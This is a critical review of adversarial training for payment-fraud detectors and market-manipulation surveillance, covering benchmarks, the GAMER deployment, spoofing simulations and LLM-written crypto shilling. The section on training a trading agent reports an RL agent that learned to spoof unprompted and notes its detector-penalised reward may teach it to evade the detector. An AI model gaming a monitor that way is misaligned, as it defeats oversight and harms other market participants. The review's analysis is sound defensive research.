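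The ensemble did best on the anonymised payments and very badly on the online and simulated ones. These figures are hard to interpret because CAPGD needs gradients and part of the ensemble is made of trees, which don't provide them. On the online payments, the ensemble did worse under the restricted attack than under an unrestricted black-box attack, where it scored 0.063.

The paper omits the clean PR-AUC of the adversarially trained models, which a bank would need to decide whether the defence is worth any loss of performance on unattacked data. Its table still allows a rough upper limit on that loss. If the attack did not accidentally improve the ranking, each trained model's clean score was at least as high as its attacked score. On the loans and the online payments, the attacked score already exceeds the undefended model's clean score, so adversarial training probably did not reduce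 clean performance there. The reduction was at most about 0.05 on the simulated payments and about 0.10 on the anonymised ones. A bank cannot work out from these figures how many more honest customers it would block at its own threshold.

The gains may be overstated. The developers trained and tested against the same attack with the same budget, and adversarial training looked best under those conditions in the credit-scoring experiments described earlier. The ten-step search may also have missed attacks that a longer one would find. And a distance budget doesn't measure whether the remaining attacks would be profitable.

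The random split is another weakness. Three of the datasets record when payments happened, so the researchers could have trained on early payments and tested on later ones. Instead, the training and test sets contain records from the same period, so the test leaves out the drift that a live detector faces. This is common practice. According to *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025), most work on the robustness of financial models assumes that the data never change.

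### TabularBench's harder attack

*TabularBench* tests adversarial training on loans more demandingly. It trained the models on a standard gradient attack that ignored the validity rules, then tested them with CAPGD followed by an evolutionary search, which both obey the rules. It attacked only risky loans that the model had correctly flagged. The table shows five types of neural network, each trained once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training. The shares of repaid loans are calculated from the published precision and recall.

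| Network | Defaults flagged, clean | Repaid loans wrongly flagged, clean | Defaults flagged, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 70% → 74% | 38% → 45% | 8% → 70% |
| RLN | 69% → 69% | 37% → 39% | 0% → 63% |
| VIME | 67% → 66% | 36% → 35% | 2% → 10% |
| STG | 66% → 17% | 36% → 6% | 54% → 12% |
| TabNet | 67% → 0% | 35% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Adversarial training has a very large benefit for TabTransformer and RLN. The benefit also held when the attack changed, which makes it better evidence for adversarial training than FraudBench's loan result. However, the training added two to six false alarms for every 100 good loans. TabTransformer began to flag more loans of both kinds, so the increase in defaults it caught does not show that its clean performance improved.

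The other networks did much worse. TabNet approved every loan after adversarial training, which still gave it 80% accuracy. The threshold may partly explain STG's collapse in recall, since its AUROC fell only from 0.709 to 0.679. Resetting the threshold might have recovered much of that recall, but the published figures do not show how well STG would then have withstood attacks.

Performance on clean data is a poor guide for choosing among these models. Its correlation with robustness was only 0.15 among loan networks with ordinary training, including those trained on additional synthetic records, but 0.76 among those with adversarial training. Synthetic records often made adversarial training more effective, but no method of generating them was always best. The simplest method, which combines half the features of one record with half the features of another from the same class, did best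 in seven of 20 comparisons.

Simonetto and colleagues conclude from similar experiments that developers can train on altered records that break the validity rules, which are easier to produce. Given VIME's 10%, developers should not rely on this in every case. The test still has to enforce the rules, because *TabularBench* also found that, in models with ordinary training, robustness against attacks that ignore the rules did not predict robustness against attacks that follow them.

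Only one of the benchmark's five datasets is financial, and it covers loan defaults, which are far more common than payment fraud. None of the attacked models uses trees. Simonetto's later doctoral thesis applies the defences to a real case at the bank BGL BNP Paribas.

### The December 2025 credit and fraud study

Baviskar offers much weaker support. The study discusses both credit and fraud, but its results come from one neural network on one credit-default dataset. Adversarial training raised AUROC from 0.735 to 0.743 on clean data and from 0.658 to 0.666 under attack. The attack still lowered the trained model's AUROC by 0.077, almost exactly as much as it had lowered the original's, though Baviskar describes the recovery as substantial. Adversarial training seems to have made the model slightly better overall without making its ranking harder to disrupt.

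The predicted probabilities improved more. Under attack, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates fell from about 8 percentage points to 3. A lender that uses these probabilities to set prices or estimate losses would value this improvement even if the ranking did not change. However, the training and test attacks were of the same type, and the validity rules mostly covered single fields. Baviskar gives confidence intervals for the damage from the attack but not for the improvement from the defence, and a gain of 0.008 in AUROC could easily be noise.

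### The missing test for tree models

None of these three studies trained tree models adversarially, although many banks use tree models. FraudBench attacks XGBoost only under protocols A and B. On the online payments, XGBoost ranks last of the three model families under A, with a PR-AUC of 0.037, and first under B, with 0.548. Protocol B mostly restores the clean ranking by discarding invalid attacks, so neither result shows which model would best withstand valid ones. *TabAttackBench* (2025) runs five attacks on four types of model, none of them tree-based.

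Banks can test their detectors without waiting for a better benchmark. The evolutionary search in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* needs only a model's scores and handles validity rules, so testers can run it on boosted trees. Melo and colleagues at Feedzai have shown how to recalculate a card's history features after each trial change. A validation team could combine the two methods to test an adversarially trained detector on an attack that the detector's developers had not used.

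## How adversarial training did in a real wave of payment fraud

In January 2023, fraudsters found weaknesses in the fraud detector of a large online payment company and altered their transactions to exploit them. The company's loss rate doubled that month. Tan and colleagues used records from the attack to test detectors on fraud that real criminals had disguised. They believe they were the first to do this. Their paper does not name the company, but three of the researchers work at Ant Group, which runs Alipay.

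Of the four detectors that had adversarial training, only one did better than ordinary training, and only slightly. GAMER, the researchers' own method, did much better.

### Two months of business payments

The data came from about 110,000 payments a day between businesses. The researchers counted a payment as fraudulent if a user complained about it, and users complained about 200 to 300 a day. Each record had 302 features, such as the amount, the frequency of payments and past irregularities.

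The detectors were trained on payments from 7 October to 26 November 2022, including 16,070 frauds and apparently about twice as many legitimate payments. The test ran from 28 November to 28 January. Few fraudsters falsified their transactions in the first 34 days, but the attacks became much worse from 1 January.

The adversarially trained models differed in the attack used to train them. PGD is the many-step gradient attack described earlier, and FGSM takes a single step. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for a very small change that fools the model. TRADES penalises changes in the score. The table gives results over the whole test period for TabNet, a neural network, and LightGBM, which uses boosted trees.

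| Method | TabNet AUROC | TabNet F1 | LightGBM AUROC | LightGBM F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.751 | 0.550 | 0.780 | 0.534 |
| CW | 0.756 | 0.583 | – | – |
| TRADES | 0.594 | 0.537 | – | – |
| PGD | 0.650 | 0.544 | – | – |
| FGSM | 0.554 | 0.516 | – | – |
| GAMER | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.808 | 0.666 |

PGD and TRADES made TabNet much worse at ranking payments and slightly lowered its F1 score. CW raised F1 by 0.033 and GAMER by 0.133. The paper gives no margin of error, so the gain from CW may be noise.

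The F1 scores are also hard to interpret. At the company's fraud rate of about 0.2%, flagging every payment would give an F1 score of about 0.005. The FGSM model scored 0.516, even though it ranked payments only a little better than chance. Either the test set must have contained far more fraud than real traffic does, or the researchers averaged the F1 scores for fraudulent and legitimate payments. They don't report which. If they sampled the test data like the training data, flagging every payment would give a score of 0.50, barely below the ordinary detector's 0.550.

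### Simulated attacks gave a more favourable picture

Before the real test, Tan and colleagues attacked a small neural network trained on the public online-payments data. They used AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, and the black-box Square Attack. The table shows F1 scores.

| Method | No attack | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
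| CW | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| TRADES | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PGD | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| FGSM | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| GAMER | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Based on these results alone, a bank might reasonably choose PGD training. Its detector would lose a good deal of accuracy in quiet periods but keep working under an attack that makes an ordinary one useless. Results were similar in simulations where fraudsters weighed the cost of each change. On the anonymised card data, the largest attack budget cut the ordinary model's F1 score to 0.28, compared with 0.70 for PGD training, 0.83 for FGSM training and 0.87 for GAMER.

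The ordinary detector held up better in the real wave than its results against AutoAttack would suggest, and PGD training brought no overall benefit. AutoAttack calculates the most damaging change it can find to every feature at once, whereas real fraudsters changed whatever they had found to work. The paper does not report which features they changed or by how much, so readers can't check how many of the changes fell within the adversarial training budget.

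GAMER's scores against simulated attacks may be too high. GAMER ignores a random selection of features each time it scores a payment, and that randomness can mislead an attack that tests each change only once. A fair attack would average over many random selections, but the paper does not mention such an attack. The real test avoids this problem because the fraudsters were not attacking GAMER.

### The game behind GAMER

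GAMER decides how often to use each feature by treating detection as a game. The fraudster chooses whether to falsify the feature, and the detector chooses whether to use it. Falsifying a feature that the detector ignores wastes the fraudster's money. The detector uses feature i with probability

pᵢ = min(1, Cᵢ / ΔUᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the cost of falsifying the feature and ΔUᵢ is the fraudster's gain from doing so, before costs, if the detector uses it. When falsification costs more than it brings in, the detector always uses the feature. The cheaper and more rewarding the falsification, the less often the detector relies on the feature.

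The paper illustrates this with one feature. The detector misses 20.71% of frauds when the feature is genuine and 37.59% when the fraudster has falsified it. If it ignores the feature and relies on other information, it misses 25%. A missed fraud brings in $50, and falsification costs $4. The fraudster's expected profit per attempt is then:

| | Fraudster falsifies | Fraudster does not |
|---|---|---|
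| Detector uses the feature | 50 × 0.3759 − 4 = $14.795 | 50 × 0.2071 = $10.355 |
| Detector ignores it | 50 × 0.25 − 4 = $8.50 | 50 × 0.25 = $12.50 |

The detector picks the probability p at which both of the fraudster's options pay the same:

14.795p + 8.5(1 − p) = 10.355p + 12.5(1 − p)

This gives p = 4 / 8.44, or about 0.474, and a profit of about $11.48. The paper gives 0.4515 and $11.342, which do not follow from its payoffs. If p were 0.4515, the fraudster would earn about $11.53 by leaving the feature unchanged. The error is small and does not affect the argument.

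*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) explains why such a strategy is attractive even if fraudsters are not rational. The equilibrium strategy minimises the most that any attacker can cost the defender. In the example, no choice earns the fraudster more than $11.48.

Tan and colleagues compare this with $14.41 under adversarial training. But in their example, GAMER can use other information, while adversarial training can only move the threshold on the falsified feature. Real adversarial training can also shift weight to features that are harder to change. A detector that never used the falsified feature would limit the fraudster to $12.50, so about 70% of GAMER's advantage over the undefended detector comes from having a good substitute for that feature, and the rest from randomising.

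The formula doesn't account for how many frauds the other information misses. If it missed 40% instead of 25%, the formula would still give 0.474 and the fraudster would earn $15.43, whereas using the feature every time would limit the fraudster to $14.80. Randomising helps only if a falsified feature is worse than no feature. The game also counts only missed fraud, so the detector faces no penalty for blocking honest customers.

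GAMER treats each feature as a separate game and assumes that experts can state the costs and gains precisely. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) criticises similar assumptions in earlier research, because the costs of manipulation are often unknown and differ between people. For example, a fraud ring that already owns hundreds of old accounts can look established more easily than a newcomer can. In simulations, though, errors of up to 300% in the estimated costs lowered GAMER's average F1 score by only 6.5%.

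One reason may be that randomly hiding features helps regardless of the costs. On the anonymised card data, GAMER's F1 score was at most 1.73% higher than that of a version that used each feature half the time. On the online payments, it was up to 16.43% higher. Using the costs also reduced the attack success rate by up to about 30% on both datasets.

### From the formula to a working detector

GAMER trains two models:

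1. The first, called the Completer, learns from all the features in the ordinary way.
2. The second, the Selector, sees a new random selection of features at each training step, with the rest set to zero. For boosted trees, the software trains many models on different selections and averages them.
3. For a new payment, GAMER measures how far the two scores differ. If the gap is larger than about 95% of those in the training data, it treats the payment as falsified and uses the Selector's answer. Otherwise it uses the Completer's.
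4. If the Completer flags the payment, GAMER flags it whatever the Selector's answer is.

Because of the last rule, GAMER flags every payment the ordinary model flags, and some others. It therefore cannot miss more fraud than the ordinary model or raise fewer false alarms. The paper gives no false-positive rate for the company's payments, so a bank cannot tell how many more honest customers GAMER would inconvenience.

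For the real test, the company's security experts sorted the 302 features into three groups and estimated the cost of falsifying a typical feature in each. They put the costs at $81, $72.25 and $42.25, against a gain of $100. The formula would give probabilities of 0.81, 0.72 and 0.42, but the researchers used the square roots, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65. They had used a square-root rule for the gain in their simulations and seem to have carried it over.

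The Selector therefore received between 65% and 90% of the features on average, or roughly 200 to 270 of them. This weakens another of the paper's arguments, that GAMER is robust because it uses far fewer features. That argument is based on a bound on how much of the space of possible records the training data can cover. If each record covers a fraction r of the range of every feature, N records with d features cover at most Nrᵈ of the space. With r = 0.1, 1,000 records could cover the whole space if there are three features, but at most 0.1% of it if there are six. Going from 302 features to 200 still leaves almost all of the space uncovered.

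### How fair the comparison was

The adversarially trained models used an image-style budget, which let every feature move by up to 50/255, or about 0.2 after rescaling. The paper describes no limits on which features could change, no validity rules and no falsification costs for these models, while GAMER had the experts' cost estimates. Kireev and colleagues had already published an adversarial training method that accounts for financial costs. Tan and colleagues cite that work and draw on it for their cost-aware simulated fraudster, but they did not test its training method.

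They also left adversarial training out of the LightGBM test, arguing that gradient methods do not suit trees. They support this by citing a paper by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the robust splits described earlier as a way around the problem.

GAMER also had the advantage of combining two models. This clearly helped, since in the daily results its F1 score was up to 19.47% higher than that of the Selector alone. An adversarially trained model could have taken the Selector's place, leaving the ordinary model to handle payments that looked unfalsified. This might have avoided much of the loss of accuracy in quiet periods.

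The results for adversarial training also pool the quiet weeks with the attack. PGD training might have helped in January and done more harm in December, as the simulations would suggest. Daily scores would show whether it did, but the paper gives them only for GAMER and its two component models.

Complaints are also imperfect labels. A commercial dispute may be labelled as fraud. Blocked payments could not lead to complaints, so the test frauds were probably ones that the company's live detector had missed. If the ordinary model resembled that detector, it would tend to miss the same frauds, which would make any different model look better.

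The researchers ran the test afterwards, on stored data. The fraudsters had adapted to the detector in use at the time and could not respond to GAMER or to the adversarially trained models. The test therefore measures how well each model handled tricks developed against another detector, which is easier than handling fraudsters who are probing the model itself.

Adversarial training copied from image recognition appears not to have helped this company over the two months. That agrees with Paladini and colleagues' results for bank transfers. No published study has tested a version tailored to payments, such as Feedzai's, against a real wave of adaptive fraud.

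### Where the 67.5% comes from

According to the paper's abstract, GAMER beat traditional ways of improving robustness and raised the F1 score by 67.5% on average. That number comes from the daily LightGBM results, which compare GAMER with its own Completer, not with any adversarially trained model.

Over the whole period, GAMER raised LightGBM's F1 score from 0.534 to 0.666, a gain of 24.7%. The larger figure is probably an average of daily percentage gains, which gives great weight to days when the ordinary model did very badly. If GAMER leaves F1 at 0.8 on one day and raises it from 0.2 to 0.5 on another, the average daily gain is 75%, but average F1 rises only 30%, from 0.50 to 0.65. GAMER's gain over the best adversarially trained TabNet model was 17%.

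However, GAMER was faster to train. Training the Selector took about 10% longer than ordinary training, while PGD and TRADES took about eight times as long.

### Fewer attempts, but more fraud elsewhere

Tan and colleagues report that the company later deployed GAMER. They estimate that it raised fraudsters' costs by about 20%, and daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. They also say regulatory data confirmed that attackers had moved to other payment platforms.

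These results are plausible. According to the company's own statistics, more than 60% of fraudsters stopped buying new accounts for falsification when the price rose, so many of them respond to costs. But the paper gives no dates, underlying data or comparison group for the deployment. Attempts might have fallen anyway, because the January wave was dying down or because of other measures.

The displacement finding also means that a drop in attempts on one platform may not reduce fraud overall. If 150 of a platform's 1,000 daily attempts move to its competitors, the platform gains but the total number of attempts stays the same. Total losses could rise if the competitors have weaker detectors. They would fall only if some fraudsters gave up or earned less after moving, and the paper includes no estimate of either.

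*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) describes an attack on Grab, a ride-hailing and payments company in Southeast Asia. Fraudsters used thousands of fake accounts to claim discounts on rides with drivers who were in on the scheme. The attack peaked in October and early November 2025, then declined in late November after Grab paused some promotions. The new detector went live on 19 December. It found up to about 300 remaining attackers a day, and the attack never returned to its peak. Without these dates, someone comparing fraud before and after the detector's launch would have credited it with the whole decline, including the part that came before the launch.

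### Other evidence from live systems

No one has published a replication of GAMER's main result, and outsiders cannot repeat it because the payment data are private. A different team, Tan and colleagues, studied the nearest equivalent, the burst of fraud at Coinbase described earlier, but they did not test adversarial training either.

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a field trial of training on simulated fraud. Its system, PaySeqGen, infers from real sequences of fraudulent payments which choices fraudsters favour after a payment succeeds or fails, then generates new sequences that follow the same preferences. PaySeqGen is related to adversarial training but isn't strictly a form of it, because it rewards the generator for behaving like past fraudsters, whereas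 Amazon's ProFraudGuard rewards its generator for fooling the detector.

Ant International retrained two live detectors with these sequences and compared them with the originals for 30 days. Among the 2% of payments with the highest scores, recall rose from 40.66% to 43.85% for one detector and from 41.79% to 44.63% for the other. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, or about $25 per payment.

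Some of this gain may have come from giving fraud more weight in training. In earlier tests on stored data, He and colleagues included a control that added the same number of repeat copies of real frauds. The table shows the percentage-point change in recall among the top 2% of scores.

| Detector | Repeated real frauds | Generated frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Ant International's production model | +1.09 | +1.62 |
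| TabFormer, a model for payment sequences | −1.68 | −1.61 |
| GraphSAGE, a model of links between payments | +1.10 | +4.56 |
| XGBoost | +0.33 | −0.05 |

Simply repeating old frauds in the training data gave the production model about two thirds of the improvement that the generated sequences gave. The live trial did not include a model trained on repeated frauds for comparison. The generated sequences did not improve XGBoost.

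Tencent has also tested a detector for disguised fraud, using live traffic at WeChat Pay. *Grad* (2025) reports that the detector, which models the relations between users, ranked fraud better than the established model. Like PaySeqGen's trial, this comparison took place under normal conditions, not during a known wave of fraudsters adapting their methods.

He and Loh argue that companies cannot run a proper experiment during an attack, because they would have to let known fraud through in the control group. Han and colleagues partly solved this problem at Ant International. From June to October 2026, they randomly assigned about 28 million payments to three detectors. At first, all three only scored small merchants' payments, without blocking any, so the researchers could see which ones led to chargebacks. For the next ten weeks, each detector made real decisions under the same limit on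 interventions. The new model's chargeback rate for those merchants was 28% lower than that of boosted trees, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 42%. Chargebacks on the latest payments had been tracked for only 11 days, so the figure could still change.

That model had no adversarial training, but the same trial design would suit a detector that has it. A company could randomly assign payments to an ordinary or an adversarially trained version of one detector and wait for the next wave of fraud. Both versions would screen for fraud, so the company wouldn't have to let known fraud through on purpose. It would also have to track fraud attempts on other platforms to measure how much fraud moved there.

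Grab's detector relies on something fraudsters cannot cheaply change. Fake accounts are easy to create in bulk, but each driver or merchant who turns the fraud into cash has to pass identity checks. He and Loh therefore look for drivers and merchants whose customers show a warning sign unusually often:

z = (p̃ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / t)

Here p is the share of all transactions with the warning sign, t is the number of transactions with a given driver or merchant, and p̃ is the share of those transactions with the sign, pulled towards p when t is small. Suppose the sign appears in 5% of all transactions and the average merchant has 100 transactions. A merchant with the sign in 300 of 400 transactions scores about 51, while one with the sign in both of its two transactions scores 0.1. In quiet periods no score exceeded about 30, so He and Loh recommend a threshold of 40.

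In the discount case, the warning sign was using a promotion, but only 16% of the customers who did so were fraudsters. Looking only at customers of drivers who scored above 10 raised precision to 91% and still caught more than 99% of known fraudsters. The researchers chose these incidents in hindsight. The method would also work less well where criminals can cash out without identity checks.

A second incident, involving stolen cards, shows how much labels can distort such results. The detector's precision was only 17% when measured against a police list of confirmed fraudsters, but investigators who checked flagged users by hand estimated it at 87% or more. The complaint labels in the GAMER study could contain similar errors, though nobody has checked how large they are.

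## Detecting market manipulation by traders who adapt

Researchers who apply adversarial training to market surveillance mostly work in simulated markets because confirmed cases of manipulation are rare. In a simulation, they know which traders are manipulating prices because they programmed those traders.

### What a surveillance model sees

An order book lists the orders to buy and sell a security that have not yet traded, grouped by price. A common summary is the imbalance between its two sides,

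(B − A) / (B + A)

where B is the total quantity on the buying side and A the total on the selling side. If each side has 5,000 shares, the imbalance is zero. A new order to buy another 5,000 raises it to 0.33, and other traders may take that as a sign of demand and bid higher. If the trader behind the order then sells some shares and cancels it, the pattern fits spoofing. But an honest market maker who makes a sale and then withdraws a bid because of bad news can leave much the same record.

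Spoofing differs from legitimate order cancellation in the trader's intent. US derivatives law defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" (Byrd, 2022, *Learning Not to Spoof*). Under guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, reckless trading does not count as spoofing. Software can only infer intent from behaviour. In an article from FIA (2015), the futures industry's trade association, developers of a surveillance tool wrote that they "cannot judge intent", so their software scored how likely a pattern was to attract a regulator's attention.

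The data available to a model also depend on who runs it. Public market data are anonymous, so an outsider cannot tell whether the same trader placed two orders. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (Kularatnam and Stathaki, 2024) uses snapshots of the whole order book, each with the price and quantity at 30 levels on each side. An exchange or broker knows which account sent each order, so its model can track one account's orders, cancellations and trades in sequence, which is much closer to the conduct the law prohibits.

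Many surveillance systems raise an alert only when trading meets a fixed set of conditions. Trading Technologies, a surveillance vendor, argues that such rules miss obvious spoofing whenever one detail falls outside a threshold. It has an interest in this argument because it sells a machine-learning alternative. Still, fixed thresholds are a weakness if manipulators can work out what they are.

### A manipulator that learns to look honest

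Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, modelled spoofing as a strategy that a profit-seeking program could learn. Their market responded in a fixed way, and no detector was learning to catch the program. Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, added a detector and let each side adapt to the other. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Simulate a market with a manipulator, and record the orders that an honest market maker would have placed in the same conditions.
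2. Train a detector to tell the two streams of orders apart.
3. Freeze the detector. Train a second model, the generator, to rewrite the manipulator's orders so that the detector mistakes them for market making.
4. Put the rewritten orders back into the simulated market and measure how far they still move prices.
5. Train a new detector on the original and rewritten orders, then return to step 3.

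The generator minimises a loss with two parts:

−ln(1 − D(x′)) + λ‖x′ − x‖²

D(x′) is the detector's estimated probability that the rewritten stream x′ comes from a manipulator. The second part of the loss penalises differences from the original stream x, since large changes could ruin the manipulation. It serves the same purpose as a distance budget, except that every change adds to the loss and there is no fixed limit.

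Wang and Wellman could measure the price effect because they could rerun the same market with different orders. They compared the average price without manipulation (P₀), with the original manipulation (P) and with the disguised version (P′):

share of price effect kept = (P′ − P₀) / (P − P₀)

If the three prices are 100,000, 100,060 and 100,030, the disguised orders keep half the effect. The researchers limited this fraction to between 0 and 1.

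The next table shows results for 2,048 test markets. The extra profit is the manipulator's profit minus the 324 earned by a trader who made the same kind of trades without the manipulative orders.

| Strategy | Profit | Extra profit from manipulation | Price effect kept | Caught by previous detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original manipulation | 411 | 87 | 1.00 | – | 100% |
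| First disguise | 362 | 38 | 0.50 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 310 | −14 | 0.30 | 0% | 100% |
| Third disguise | 303 | −21 | 0.22 | 0% | 100% |

The first disguise evaded the detector almost every time and kept 44% of the extra profit. The second and third left the manipulator no better off than trading without the manipulative orders. The two negative figures are not statistically different from zero. The third disguise also kept very little of the price effect, since the simulated market maker, which was not trying to mislead anyone, had a price effect of 0.15 on the same measure.

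Retraining taught the detector to recognise every disguise it had seen, but never helped it catch the next one. However, each new disguise had to look more like honest trading, which made it less profitable. Adversarial training could therefore deter manipulation even if the detector always misses each new disguise at first, but the regulator would have to retrain it before the manipulator had earned much from the current one.

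The fall in profit may also reflect the generator's design. The researchers trained it to fool the detector while changing the orders as little as possible, but did not include profit in its loss function. A manipulator who optimised for both evasion and profit might keep more of the gain. Wang and Wellman acknowledge that a cleverer disguise might do better, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) repeats the warning. The researchers also kept only simulations in which the original manipulation had clearly moved the price, about a third of the total. This selection favours the original strategy and may explain part of the drop in profit after the first disguise.

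### False alarms and the limits of simulation

Wang and Wellman's detectors had to recognise only one kind of honest trader, but Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) included several in *TradeGauntlet*. They used a search program to find simulated trading patterns that fixed surveillance rules would miss, then tested a simple learned detector on those patterns. It caught all 2,400 test sessions of them. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large honest market maker, but none of 400 sessions by other honest traders. The researchers had set the threshold to allow at most 5% false alarms across all the honest traders in the training data, so the rate for one kind of trader could be much higher. An exchange that relied on such a detector might repeatedly investigate the firms that supply most of its liquidity.

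The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the detector would catch other forms of manipulation, because the training data came from the same family of patterns as the test. Some of the simulated attacks also transferred poorly to real share prices. When Nandi and colleagues replayed them on those prices, without any limits on orders, the fixed rules caught them in 16 to 23 of 30 periods. Searching for new attacks on real prices cut that to three or four. Training a detector only on attacks developed in a calm simulated market may therefore teach it to catch manipulation that would fail in a real market anyway.

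### Training a trading agent not to spoof

A detector can also influence how trading software behaves before the software reaches the market. Byrd studied an agent that uses reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn more. Its developers might want only profit, but the agent could learn that spoofing is profitable. Byrd suggests that such accidental spoofing may not currently violate US law, which requires intent; recklessness is not enough.

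The simulated market had about 1,000 traders, including ten fast ones who predicted price moves from the order book. Byrd first added a hand-written spoofing program and trained detectors to recognise its behaviour in sequences of 20 actions. The chosen detector made 37 mistakes on roughly 520,000 test sequences, of which about 17,000 came from spoofing.

That result is much better than anyone should expect in a real market. The detector needed only the type and direction of each action, and prices and quantities added nothing useful. Byrd's description of the honest traders includes no market makers who quote on both sides, so the detector was never tested on the hardest distinction, which is between manipulators and those market makers.

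Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with a learning agent and used the detector to guide it in two ways. One method reduces the reward r for a profitable trade according to the detector's score Θ:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

A $100 profit counts as $10 if the detector scores the recent actions at 0.9. The other method scores each possible action before the agent chooses one, then makes the agent less likely to choose suspicious actions. The table shows average daily results.

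| Trading agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Result for fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learning agent that cannot cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learning agent without guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Guided through its rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Guided through its choice of actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

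The last column leaves out the fast trader closest to the exchange, whose results Byrd reports separately. The unguided agent learned to spoof without being told to. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), which reviews several such simulations, finds that agents often learn to spoof and that this makes simulated markets less efficient.

With guidance, the detector's score fell by at least 90% while the agent kept about a third of its profit. Byrd concludes that the guided agents make money without learning to spoof, but the results in the table leave this uncertain. Compared with the honest strategy, the guided agents earned about 40 times as much, and the fast traders, the main victims of spoofing in this market, lost about 50 times as much. The agents may have found a better legitimate strategy, or a form of manipulation that the detector does not recognise.

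The reward formula cannot distinguish between these explanations. It rewards the agent for profitable trades that get a low score, which is nearly the same incentive that Wang and Wellman gave their generator to evade detection. Byrd accepts that guidance can prevent only what the detector recognises and recommends using several detectors. A firm should also test the finished agent with a detector that was not used in its training, and measure what happens to other traders.

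### Real order books with weak labels

Kularatnam and Stathaki used real data on five US-traded securities from five exchanges. They had no confirmed cases of manipulation, so they wrote an algorithm to label suspicious sequences and trained a neural network on its labels. This is weak supervision, in which a quick but imperfect method replaces human labelling. The network, a temporal convolutional network, detects patterns across successive snapshots and uses only past information, as a live system must.

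The network reached 91% accuracy in its best test, but that test included only sequences labelled as spoofing, which the network had to classify as being on the buying or the selling side. A second test, closer to the real task, added neutral sequences. Accuracy was still 86%, but the F1 score dropped from 80% to 46%.

Both results measure agreement with an algorithm. A slightly different version of that algorithm labelled the validation data, which makes the test a little harder but does not show whether any trader was spoofing. Kularatnam and Stathaki propose that experts review the flagged sequences and that software then rank new alerts by their similarity to the confirmed ones. They had not yet tested that stage. Their method includes no adversarial training, but it could give an adversarially trained detector better examples to start from.

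### A test on days that a regulator identified

Chen and Hybinette (2026), in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, ran a rarer kind of test, using dates on which the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) alleged manipulation of options on a bank-share index. They trained detectors on 2022 data, set the thresholds on 2023 data and kept 2024 data for the test. The detectors learned what normal trading looks like and flagged departures from it, paying particular attention to how fast option values were changing.

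The best detector flagged 41 of the 209 test days, including all ten that SEBI had identified. Picking 41 days at random would find about two of the ten. But ten cases are too few to establish near-perfect recall, because a detector that catches 75% of such days would still find all ten about one time in 18.

Precision was 24% if the other 31 flagged days were free of manipulation, but nobody has established that they were. A regulator lists the days it can support with evidence, and it may miss others. Chen and Hybinette found that the same features drove the alerts on listed and unlisted days, which they consider consistent with undiscovered manipulation. This is weak evidence for undiscovered manipulation, because the detector has only three features and flags days when they look unusual, so its alerts would tend to resemble one another anyway.

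Even the ten positive labels are allegations. SEBI accused the trading firm Jane Street of manipulating the index, which the firm denies (Chakraborty and Bhatia, 2026, *Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud*).

On two days, SEBI alleged a different method of manipulation, which lacked the sharp rise and fall that the main feature was meant to capture. Several of the weaker detectors missed one of those days. In Chen and Hybinette's tests on thinly traded US shares, the shape of the price movement still helped to identify alleged manipulation, but its speed did not. A detector may therefore need different features when manipulators change their methods or when it is used in a different market.

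In published work, no one appears to have trained a detector against a simulated manipulator and then tested it on enforcement dates like these. Such a test would show whether training on simulated disguises helps a detector find real manipulation. Researchers would have to finalize the detector before looking at the dates, as Chen and Hybinette did.

### Promotional posts in crypto markets

Some manipulators use words to move prices. In crypto markets, people who own a token may praise it on social media to attract buyers and then sell, a practice known as shilling. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hide-and-Shill*, trained a detector for such posts against a language model that writes them. Each round of training works as follows:

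1. One language model proposes a promotional strategy, based on the results of earlier rounds.
2. A second model, DeepSeek-32B, writes the posts, and simulated followers reply.
3. The detector decides which comments are manipulative. It combines a smaller language model with data on the users and the token's price.
4. The simulator calculates how the price responds, and the detector earns a reward and updates itself.

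Leaving aside a penalty for processing too much information, the detector earns

ln(1 + |change in price| / starting price)

for each correct decision. A correct decision earns 0.18 if the price moves by 20%, 0.01 if it moves by 1% and nothing if it does not move. The detector therefore learns most from posts that precede large price changes and little from failed or slow campaigns.

In the main test, DeepSeek-32B wrote 1,000 "stealth" posts that promoted tokens without the usual promotional phrases. The detector caught 892. The next best method, a version of DeepSeek-32B trained on labelled examples without the adversarial rounds, caught 689. A model of the links between users caught 537, and one based on the text's sentiment caught 412.

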